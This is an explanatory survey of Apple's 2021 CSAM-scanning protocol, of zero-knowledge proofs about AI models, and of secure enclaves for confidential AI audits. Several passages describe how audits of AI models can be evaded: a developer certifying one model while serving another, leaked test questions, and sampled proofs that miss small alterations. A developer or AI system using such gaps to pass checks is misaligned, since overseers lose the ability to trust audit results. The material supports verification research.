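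The threshold in step 5 uses secret sharing, as SecureDNA's keyservers do, but with a curve that takes more than 30 points to determine instead of a line that takes two. To stop Apple from counting matches below the threshold, the phone also uploads *synthetic* vouchers that look like matches but contain useless shares. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) gives the example of an account with 95 apparent matches, 25 of them real. Apple could not recover the key or tell which 25 were real.

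Under the protocol's formal definition, Apple's servers learn which vouchers are neither real nor synthetic matches, even below the threshold. How well the real matches are hidden depends on how many synthetic ones the phone creates. In its threat review, Apple (2021) made the slightly stronger claim that its servers would learn nothing about a user's photos below the threshold.

### The arithmetic of false matches

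A perceptual hash sometimes gives two unrelated photos the same string. Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with the American list and found three false matches. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one false match per million photos, about 33 times the measured rate.

At that rate, an innocent person with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one false match (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Among a billion such people, about 10 million would have at least one. Even at the measured rate, about 300,000 would.

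If errors are independent, the threshold almost eliminates the problem. The number of false matches in an account then follows a Poisson distribution, here with a mean of 0.01, and the chance of at least *k* matches is about 0.01ᵏ/*k*!. For five matches, this is below one in a trillion, Apple's target for wrongly flagging an account. For 30, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁹³. According to Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Apple chose 30 because it assumed a library larger than any real user's. A threshold of 30 meets the target for a library of roughly 6 million photos.

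But photos in a library are not independent. Someone selling a sofa might take 40 nearly identical pictures of it, and a hash that ignores small differences will tend to give them all the same string. If that string happens to be on the list, all 40 count as matches, because Apple's protocol counts photos separately even if their hashes are equal. As an extreme case, suppose a library of 10,000 photos consists of 250 such sets, each with a one in a million chance of matching. About 250 in a million such accounts would then wrongly pass the threshold, or 250,000 in a billion.

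Error rates may also vary between types of photo. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test photos showed, and that the hash might not work equally well on all images. Apple's test on adult pornography was too small to settle this. If the true error rate for such images were five in a million, a sample of 500,000 would have about an 8% chance of producing no false matches.

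Within weeks of the announcement, researchers created different images with the same NeuralHash. Apple's second hash was meant to catch deliberate false matches. Apple's reviewers would have caught the rest before anyone filed a report, but only by looking at small copies of an innocent person's photos.

### What rested on Apple's word

Few critics disputed the mathematics. Bellare, in *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System*, added a second proof to Apple's own, but pointed out that a proof rules out attacks in an abstract model and doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in a real system. Apple's claims had very different kinds of support:

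| Claim | What supported it |
|---|---|
| Users can't read the list. | A proof, assuming that nobody can find the secret exponent |
| Apple can't see photos that don't match the list. | A proof, if the phone's software follows the protocol |
| Apple can't see matching photos below the threshold. | A proof, on the same condition |
| The software checks only photos going to iCloud. | Outside researchers' inspection of the operating system |
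| Every user has the same list. | A published hash of the list, and the same kind of inspection |
| The list contains only abuse images. | The child-safety organisations and the two-government rule |
| Apple won't add or report anything else. | Apple's promise |

The sixth claim was the most contentious. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, an outside review that Apple published, Pinkas wrote that the system could reveal no information about photos without abuse content. The proof covers photos that are not on the list, so it supports this statement only if every entry on the list is an abuse image. Apple couldn't check this because it had only the hashes. This is the problem of input authenticity, but here the doubtful data belong to the party doing the searching.

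Apple's threat review assumed that images that did not show abuse might get onto the list through error or coercion. An auditor could have confirmed that Apple built the list from the organisations' hashes and added nothing, but could not have checked what the original images showed. Human review offered more protection, because matches to a protest photo planted by a government would have led to no reports unless the government had also coerced Apple's reviewers. Apple said it would refuse any such request, but a company has to obey the law wherever it sells phones, and no protocol can show how it would respond to a legal order.

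### The case against client-side scanning

*Client-side scanning* means checking content on the user's device before it is encrypted or uploaded. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known case against it. Fourteen security researchers wrote the paper, including Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography.

The 2021 paper "Bugs in Our Pockets" argued that client-side scanning, unlike a wiretap or a search of a seized phone, doesn't target a suspect, and that governments would press to extend it beyond abuse images. The paper also rejected the claim that scanning on the device is a security feature, because it gives outsiders a new way into devices that hold everything from to-do lists to family photos. It called the help that scanning can give law enforcement "at best problematic", since such systems can fail and criminals can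 evade them.

The cryptographers who defended Apple addressed a narrower question. Bellare wrote in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that a naive search would mean scanning every user's photos unencrypted, and that Apple had found a way to detect offenders without doing so. As with the intersection warrant, the strength of this argument depends on what the protocol replaces. In 2021, Apple held the keys to its users' iCloud photos, so it could have read them all on its servers, but using the same method on end-to-end encrypted messages would add a search. Apple's defenders and critics therefore disagreed less about the protocol than about how far its use would spread.

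Child-protection bodies object to searching only people already under suspicion, the alternative that many critics prefer. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, called this a mistake given the scale of the problem, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. Her colleague Dan Sexton dismissed experts' technical worries as misconceptions about how detection works. The point about scale is strong, because a match with a known image is often what first makes someone a suspect, but the worry about what governments might add to the list of known images remains.

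Apple postponed the launch within a month and dropped the plan in December 2022, telling *WIRED* that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, it said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give thieves new ways to steal data and could lead to demands for bulk surveillance. Critics of the plan had made largely the same arguments. Apple kept a feature that warns children about nude images. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children*, the phone analyzes the images itself and does not send the result to anyone.

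### Proving what a hash list contains

Proofs could replace some of the trust that Apple asked for. Decentralized Thoughts pointed out that Apple's table needed spare slots, where a dishonest company could hide extra entries. The child-safety organisations could certify the genuine hashes, and Apple could then prove in zero knowledge that the table contained those hashes and the spare slots held only random numbers.

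Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer went further in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), and released code that applies their methods to Apple's protocol, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *public-verification*. They designed three checks that the public could use:

- **Approval.** Outside groups sign the list, and anyone can verify that all of them approved the version in use.
- **Absence.** The company proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list, without revealing what is. A newspaper could ask about a famous protest photo, for example.
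- **Notification.** Users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched their photos.

A proof of absence covers only the images someone asks about, and the company can't answer every request, because unlimited questions would gradually reveal the list. Approval by several groups makes secret additions harder, especially if the groups distrust one another, but each group still has to look at the images or trust someone who has. As with the encrypted classifier described earlier, none of these checks would stop a legislature from openly adding a new category.

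### The law in Europe in late 2026

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation, called "Chat Control" by critics, that would let authorities order online services to scan for abuse images and for attempts to groom children. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted services and, for images, lasted up to 24 months. The European Parliament excluded encrypted services from its version in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping mandatory orders. By autumn 2026, both Parliament and Council opposed the original proposal's client-side scanning of encrypted messages, according to the German report *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

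Companies may voluntarily scan unencrypted messages only under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and the EU restored it in July. It now runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted services, according to MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026). The recitals of the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) say that voluntary scanning helps identify and rescue victims but interferes with the privacy of all users. They also call on companies to publish their error rates every year, which would give outsiders better evidence than Apple's single test.

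On 2 December, negotiators still disagreed on important points of the permanent regulation, which they hoped to finish on 8 December. Parliament wanted to allow searches only of specific suspects, with a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The Council worried that this would detect fewer abuse images than voluntary scanning. Ireland, then chairing the Council, proposed making the voluntary exemption permanent and adding orders aimed at individual users or parts of a service. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the Irish text would also remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning after all.

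That week, more than 600 scientists from 34 countries urged the EU to support Parliament's position. According to TechRadar, they wrote that nobody can currently build a detector of new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. A threshold like Apple's would be useless at such rates, because at 2% a library of 10,000 innocent photos would produce about 200 false matches, compared with 0.01 under Apple's assumption for known images.

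Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private communications. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government has approved. While Parliament was debating the bill, a minister said that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible.

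## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models, 2021 to 2026

People who use an AI model over the internet see its answers but not the model. A provider could secretly run a smaller, cheaper model than the one it advertises, and the public has to trust a developer that claims to have kept medical records out of its training data. Disclosing the model's *weights* (the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training) and its training data would help to check such claims, but the weights are valuable and the data may be private.

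Since about 2021, cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs for three kinds of claim:

- This output came from the committed model. The provider has published a commitment to its weights *θ*, and proves that the model with those weights turns the input *x* into the output *y*.
- This model came from the committed data by the stated procedure. The developer proves that *θ* = Train(*D*), where *D* is the dataset behind another commitment.
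- This model or its data has a certain property. The developer proves, say, that the model makes at most 5% errors on an agreed test, or that a certain photo is not in *D*.

A proof of one claim about a model doesn't establish other claims about it. A bank can prove that its committed model rejected a loan application without showing that the model was trained on lawful data, and a developer can follow its stated procedure exactly and still end up with a bad model.

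### Turning a neural network into arithmetic

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple curve or threshold to the results and passes them on. Proof systems can handle multiplication and addition, but they work on whole numbers in a *finite field*, usually the remainders modulo a large prime. The prover therefore scales up the weights and inputs and rounds them to whole numbers. On a scale of 100, a weight of 0.374 becomes 37 and an input of 0.52 becomes 52. Their product, 1,924, represents 0.1924 on a scale of 10,000, so the prover divides it by 100 and rounds it to 19 before the next layer.

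Each of these steps becomes a constraint, as the rules about moving warheads did. The witness contains the weights and every intermediate value. Some steps, such as taking an exponential or a square root, are awkward to express as equations. For these, a public table lists every permitted input-output pair, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

Numbers that get too large wrap around, as they could in the sum of the chemical firms' stocks. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) warn in *ZKBoost* that a dishonest prover can exploit wraparound to make an invalid model pass, so they add checks that every value stays within its proper range.

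Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic, but a verifier doesn't have to repeat it. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut in the 1970s. Suppose the prover claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random list of numbers, here *r* = (1, 2), and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. On the left, *Br* is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and multiplying this by *A* gives (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). On the right, *Cr* is (19 + 44, 43 + 100), which is also (63, 143). If the prover had put 51 in place of 50, the right side would have been (63, 145), and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

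For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications (4,096³), while this check takes about 50 million (3 × 4,096²).

The check can miss an error. With *r* = (1, 0), for example, the verifier would have multiplied the altered entry by zero. A prover that knew *r* in advance could also have put 45 and 49 in the bottom row, because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. The prover therefore has to commit to *C* before the verifier picks *r*. If an entry of *C* is wrong, then for any choice of the other entries of *r*, at most one value of the entry that multiplies it hides the error. So if the verifier picks the entries of *r* at random from the whole field, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*, which is negligible for a 255-bit prime.

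Freivalds' verifier has to see the matrices, but here the weights are secret. Many modern proofs instead use the *sumcheck* protocol, which checks a sum over committed data and needs the data's value at only one random point. This suits neural networks because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. For example, suppose the prover has committed to 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims they add up to 10. The prover treats them as the values of the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

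1. The prover adds up the two values of *y* and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = 3 + 4*x*. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The verifier picks *x* = 5 at random. Since *g*(5) = 23, the prover now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(5, *y*) = 11 + *y*. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 11 + 12 = 23.
4. The verifier picks *y* = 3 at random and calculates *h*(3) = 14. It asks the prover to open the commitment at that point, and finds that *f*(5, 3) is indeed 14.

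A prover that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the random *x* would almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim, which the opening in step 4 would expose. Doubling the data adds only one round, so a sum of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. The lines reveal something about the numbers, so zero-knowledge versions mask the lines with random values.

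### From image classifiers to language models

The early systems dealt with image-recognition networks. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to produce a 341-kilobyte proof of one classification by VGG-16, a network with 15 million weights. Mystique, from about the same time, handled a network with more than 100 layers.

In 2024, zkLLM extended such proofs to large language models, which read and write text in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The proof was under 200 kilobytes.

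Training is much harder to prove than a single output. In every iteration, the computer runs the model on some examples, works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Garg and others published practical proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one layer, the same year. Kaizen, published in 2024, proves training for networks with several layers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each iteration for a network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, a run of 10,000 iterations would take 102 days to prove.

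ZkAudit, also from 2024, combined proofs of training with proofs about properties. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a developer can prove that it trained a model properly and then prove its answers to an auditor's questions about the hidden data and weights. The auditor might ask whether the training data contained a copyrighted work, or whether a recommendation system was censoring certain posts. Without the training proof, the developer could answer questions about a harmless dataset that had nothing to do with the model.

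### Fine-tuning, trees and whole answers

Companies often adapt an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. A common method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, the add-on may consist of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total. A zero-knowledge proof of this training must still cover the whole model's calculation, but the only weight updates it has to cover are the add-on's. *VeriLoRA* (2025) uses this approach for models with up to 13 billion weights.

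*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to certify the whole fine-tuning run. The developer commits to its data sources and their licences in a Merkle tree, proves each step, and folds the proofs into one. The protocol can also prove that the developer picked the training examples by the declared rule. The paper reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, which would be much faster than VeriLoRA, but Xia and colleagues could not find the model's size in the preprint, so the comparison means little.

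Researchers have also developed proofs for *boosted decision trees*, which banks often use for jobs such as fraud detection. A decision tree sorts records by questions such as "Is the income above 30,000?", and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model was trained correctly with XGBoost, a popular version. Repeating the training inside a proof would be slow, because the prover would have to sort records into branches without revealing which branch each record went to, and finish each tree before starting the next.

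Melissaris and colleagues' method for proving that XGBoost training was done correctly starts from the finished trees. For each record, it computes the leaf reached in each tree and the running score after each tree. It can then check all the trees in parallel, testing whether each question was the best one available and each leaf has the right value. They prove that the check succeeds exactly when real training would have produced the same trees. They also replaced XGBoost's floating-point arithmetic, whose results can differ slightly between computers, with rounded whole numbers, which changed accuracy by less than 1% on three real datasets. No earlier proof covered XGBoost, so they compared speeds on random forests, a simpler kind of model, where their method was 3 to 6 times faster than an earlier system called Sparrow.

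Recent systems prove a language model's whole answer at once. A model produces one token at a time, and a separate proof for each token would have to cover all the earlier text again. For a 64-token question and a 512-token answer, separate proofs would cover about 164,000 token positions in total, while a single proof covers fewer than 600. DeepProve's developers reported that their system, which takes this approach, reached 64 tokens a minute in one setting. Xia and colleagues independently repeated the test on their own computer and reached 57.

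Scaramuzza and colleagues present software for carrying out audits, which stores what an organisation has committed to, helps it choose a proof system and runs the proof. The time the software adds stayed stable as the models grew, and became negligible for larger proofs. They think full zero-knowledge proofs make most sense for audits on demand, while a service that answers requests continuously might do better to prove a random sample.

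The table shows the resources these systems use. Xia and colleagues measured the figures for DeepProve and VeriLoRA. The others come from the systems' developers or from comparisons in later papers, and a dash marks a figure missing from those comparisons. The tests used different machines and security levels, so only large differences are meaningful.

| What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
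|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN: one image | 15 million | 88 s | – | 341 KB |
| Garg and others: training a logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s | 30 s | 350 MB |
| Kaizen: one training iteration | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZkAudit: one training iteration | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s | 9 KB |
| zkLLM: reading 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | – | under 200 KB |
| DeepProve: 64-token question, 512-token answer | 270 million | 1,319 s | 3.9 s | 18 MB |
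| VeriLoRA: one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 s | 47 s | – |
| Akgül and colleagues: one fine-tuning step | – | 17–31 s | under 0.2 s for the whole run | 4–6 MB for the whole run |
| Liang and colleagues: one test on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s | 17–20 MB |

### Where the time goes

Proving takes so long partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The witness is also very large. Xia and colleagues note that a single LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

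Measurements of six provers, published in November 2026, showed that no single step dominated. With VeriLoRA and the 7-billion-weight model, opening commitments took 47% of the time for a 64-token input but only 26% for a 2,048-token input. Opening the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of input length, while opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the short input and 54.6 seconds for the long one. With zkLLM on 2,048 tokens, the largest share of the time, 44%, went to recalculating the model in field arithmetic to produce the witness.

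Speeding up one step may therefore not help much. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's software to speed it up, but some slowed it down, so the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also reviewed 20 designs for faster hardware. Only three had been tested on a neural network, in each case an image classifier.

A proof can fail because the processor has too little memory. Proving one LoRA step on the model with 13 billion weights needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor had, but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

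Proving a single output takes much less computation than it used to. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found that most of the computation came from the weights, not the text. Doubling the input from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. One proof can therefore cover many requests with little extra computation. The method proves a sample of the layers and has completed one run on a model with 70 billion weights. Sampling works well against a provider that swaps in a different model, because nearly every layer would be wrong, but less well against a small change. If a model has 80 layers and the verifier samples 8, a provider that alters one layer escapes detection 90% of the time.

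*Sable* (2026) works in a small finite field and proves the model's calculation bit for bit. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. At $2.50 per processor-hour, proving a sequence of about 4,000 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and one of about 16,000 costs 28 cents. Proving one request in 100 would increase a provider's computing bill by 41 to 50%. A bank might accept that increase for loan decisions, but a free chatbot probably couldn't. The company Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but Xia and colleagues note that the figure comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

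In the comparisons above, the largest model with a proved training update to every weight had 10.1 million weights, and each proof covered a single iteration. VeriLoRA handles a model with 13 billion weights, but only by leaving nearly all of them fixed, and its developers estimate that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run on the same machines would take 250 years. Even at the ratio Sable achieves for single outputs, it would take more than ten years. More machines would shorten that time, but a company developing a leading model already uses as many as it can get.

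Xia and colleagues suggest that developers could commit to the state of the model throughout training and prove only a random sample of the steps. If a developer cheated in 1% of the steps, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 300 steps on the larger model would take 27 hours. But if the developer cheated in only one step in a million, the sample would almost certainly miss it. Researchers still have to find out how much computing it would take to make commitments throughout training. Other proposals use confidential chips or rerun parts of the training instead of using proofs.

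### Testing the finished model

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out another drawback for developers. A proof of training hides the data but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The verifier has to know the procedure to know what has been proved.

Liang and colleagues avoid both the cost and the disclosure by proving a property of the finished model:

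1. The auditor chooses a test and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test inputs and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them, and sends the score and a proof that it is correct.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts the model if the score is within the range.

The order matters for the same reason as in Freivalds' check. A developer that knew the test inputs before step 2 could train a model to do well only on them.

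The standard test measures how well the model predicts each token of a text. Its score, called the *loss*, is lower when the predictions are better. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, adapting a model to biomedical writing lowered its loss on biomedical texts from 1.32 to 0.99. A developer could use a proof of this kind to show that it had trained a specialised model. The auditor could also test whether the model does equally well for two groups of people or refuses dangerous requests. Another test could check whether the model predicts a private document suspiciously well, which would suggest that the document was in its training data.

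Proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, after a one-time commitment that takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. They timed the parts of the calculation separately on made-up data and added up the results, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer.

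This method can't show how the developer trained the model, including what data the developer used or whether it followed a safety rule. A suspicious score on a private document would only hint that the document was in the training data, while ZkAudit could prove whether it was in the committed dataset.

The score also covers only the inputs the auditor tried. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. If the auditor tests 1,000 requests at random, it has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Each test also reveals its inputs to the developer, so the auditor needs new ones to test the next version.

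### What a valid proof leaves open

Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's cars ran differently during emissions tests. An AI developer could similarly prove that one model passes the audit and give its customers another. The proof would still be valid, because it concerns the committed model and not the one that answers customers.

To close this gap, the provider has to prove that its answers come from the same committed model. As with training steps, proving a random sample may be enough if the provider can't predict which answers will be chosen. But the sample has to be drawn from all requests, and the proofs wouldn't reveal a separate service that the provider kept out of the scheme.

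Most proofs are about a rounded copy of the model, while customers normally use a version with floating-point numbers. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore measures how closely the copy matches the original and reports this separately from the strength of the proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) argues that the commitment should cover what actually runs, including any hidden instructions the provider adds to a customer's request. Because floating-point results vary slightly, its proofs allow a small share of the calculation and of the tokens to break the rules. This makes the proofs more realistic, but with a limit of 1%, for example, the provider could freely choose 10 tokens of a 1,000-token answer.

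A proof can show that the provider used the committed weights, but not that they are any good. Xia and colleagues mention 2026 research showing that a model can have the declared design and number of weights, do no more work than a much smaller one, and still pass. A customer who paid for a large model would also need to test its abilities.

None of these proofs can show that the developer trained nothing else. A company could prove that it trained one model entirely on licensed books, yet train another on pirated books without declaring it. Solving this problem of undeclared activity requires evidence about the company's computers, not its models. The committed data also raise the problem of input authenticity. A publisher's signature could show where a training text came from, but not that its contents were true or harmless.

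The hardest gap to close is between the property being proved and what people mean by safety. A developer can prove that its model refused 99% of an auditor's dangerous requests, but the model's safety also depends on the other 1%, on the requests the auditor didn't try and on what people can do with the model's permitted answers. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

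Some safety tests don't fit into an ordinary proof because they depend on a person's judgement or on an experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that in such cases a prover can't, in general, keep its data secret, even if the verifier has plenty of time.

One example is a company that claims its secret molecule passes a series of laboratory tests. The results are modeled as a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, filled in at random. If the verifier accepted the claim without looking at the molecule's row, a dishonest company could pick a molecule that fails, pretend that its row shows only passes, and send exactly the messages that an honest company would send. The verifier therefore has to look up the results itself, and it can't do that without knowing which molecule to look up. The theorem covers tests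 in general, so a particular test with more structure than a random table might still allow a private proof.

Signatures can get around the theorem. If the laboratory signs each result, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds a signed pass for every test, without the verifier looking anything up. An AI developer could similarly ask expert reviewers to sign their verdicts on its model's answers. The reviewers would see the answers, and everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

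## Attested hardware as a substitute for proofs, 2023 to 2026

A signature can replace a proof when the verifier trusts the signer, which might be a laboratory, a panel of experts or a computer chip. A chip can sign a statement about which program it is running, called an *attestation*. A verifier who trusts the chip can then believe the program's output without a proof. The chip can also hide the program's data from the computer's owner. A chip that does both comes close to the imaginary referee of secure multi-party computation.

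Attested hardware gives a weaker guarantee than a zero-knowledge proof, which is sound whatever equipment the prover uses. An attestation is worthless if the chip's maker is dishonest or somebody has extracted the chip's secrets. Many designers accept this weakness because proofs are slow. Even the faster proofs about large models take 40 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself, while attested hardware usually slows the calculation by a few percent.

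### Inside an enclave

A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. It suits companies that rent cloud computers and don't want the provider to see their data. The first generation, such as Intel's SGX of 2015, protected a single program and had little memory. Later versions from Intel and AMD protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

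Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the mechanism, which has these steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud provider's own software sees only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
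3. As the enclave's software loads, each layer hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The resulting hashes are the *measurement*.
4. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

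The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old attestation. The enclave's public key prevents the owner from showing the verifier a genuine attestation and then diverting the data to another machine.

A measurement is only a hash, so the verifier also has to know which software produces it. The best solution is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. If the owner has substituted other software, one honest person who rebuilds the file can expose the substitution. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, because the makers keep that code secret. The attestation does include the firmware's version, so a verifier can at least refuse versions with known flaws.

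The verifier also has to read the software, because a chip will attest to a bad program too. For example, if the program allows remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change it. Enclave software therefore usually has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and can send out very little data.

### What the protection costs

Enclaves were of little use for large AI models while they existed only on general-purpose processors. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a model with 8 billion weights in such an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without it, and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Using general-purpose cores instead of a graphics processor raised the price about 22-fold, and the enclave then roughly doubled it.

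NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor to support enclaves, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. NVIDIA described the feature in 2023, and it was still in public beta in 2024. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that using enclaves reduced language models' throughput by 4 to 8%, and by less when the processor handled more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reported a fairly stable loss, though the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

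The newer B200 does better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each test twice on the same machine, with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four processors and 3% on eight. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

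Nearly all of the measured slowdown came from communication. Calculations inside the processor run at full speed, but the system has to encrypt everything that travels between chips. Each command to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated step of text generation with 181 commands, the protection raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Bundling the commands into a single submission cut the slowdown to 4%. Badly configured software can therefore lose 30 to 40% of its speed, even though the same hardware can run with almost no loss.

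Training on eight processors lost 10 to 13% of its speed because the processors exchange far more data. At that rate, a three-month training run would take one to two weeks longer, whereas proving every step of it could take centuries.

### A secret test of a secret model

Evaluators often want to keep their test questions out of the developer's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of 31 models. But sending questions through the developer's ordinary online service reveals them to the developer, and developers rarely let outsiders copy their models' weights.

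An enclave offers a way out. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret dangerous requests and wants to know how many of them a developer's secret model refuses. Combining the procedures of Trask and colleagues and Schnabl and colleagues, the audit runs as follows:

1. The two parties agree on what the audit will measure and who will receive the result.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. It can switch the machine off, but has no other special powers over it.
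3. Each party asks for an attestation and checks it.
4. The developer sends its weights and code to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The evaluator does the same with its requests and scoring program. They may have exchanged dummy versions beforehand to make sure that the two programs fit together.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave puts the 1,000 requests to the model and scores the answers.
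7. It releases the score, say 930 refusals, with an attestation that contains hashes of the model, the test and the result. Then it erases everything else and shuts down.

Step 5 is awkward when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code if the enclave restricts those parts to approved functions. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out. The other party then knows the hidden code can't leak that party's secrets, even without knowing what the code does.

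The score, a number between 0 and 1,000, reveals only about 10 bits of information, while a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights contains 32 billion bits. An evaluator with a rigged scoring program would need more than three billion runs to extract the whole model. Extracting a short secret, such as a paragraph of hidden instructions, would take far fewer runs, so the developer still has a reason to read the scoring program and limit the number of runs.

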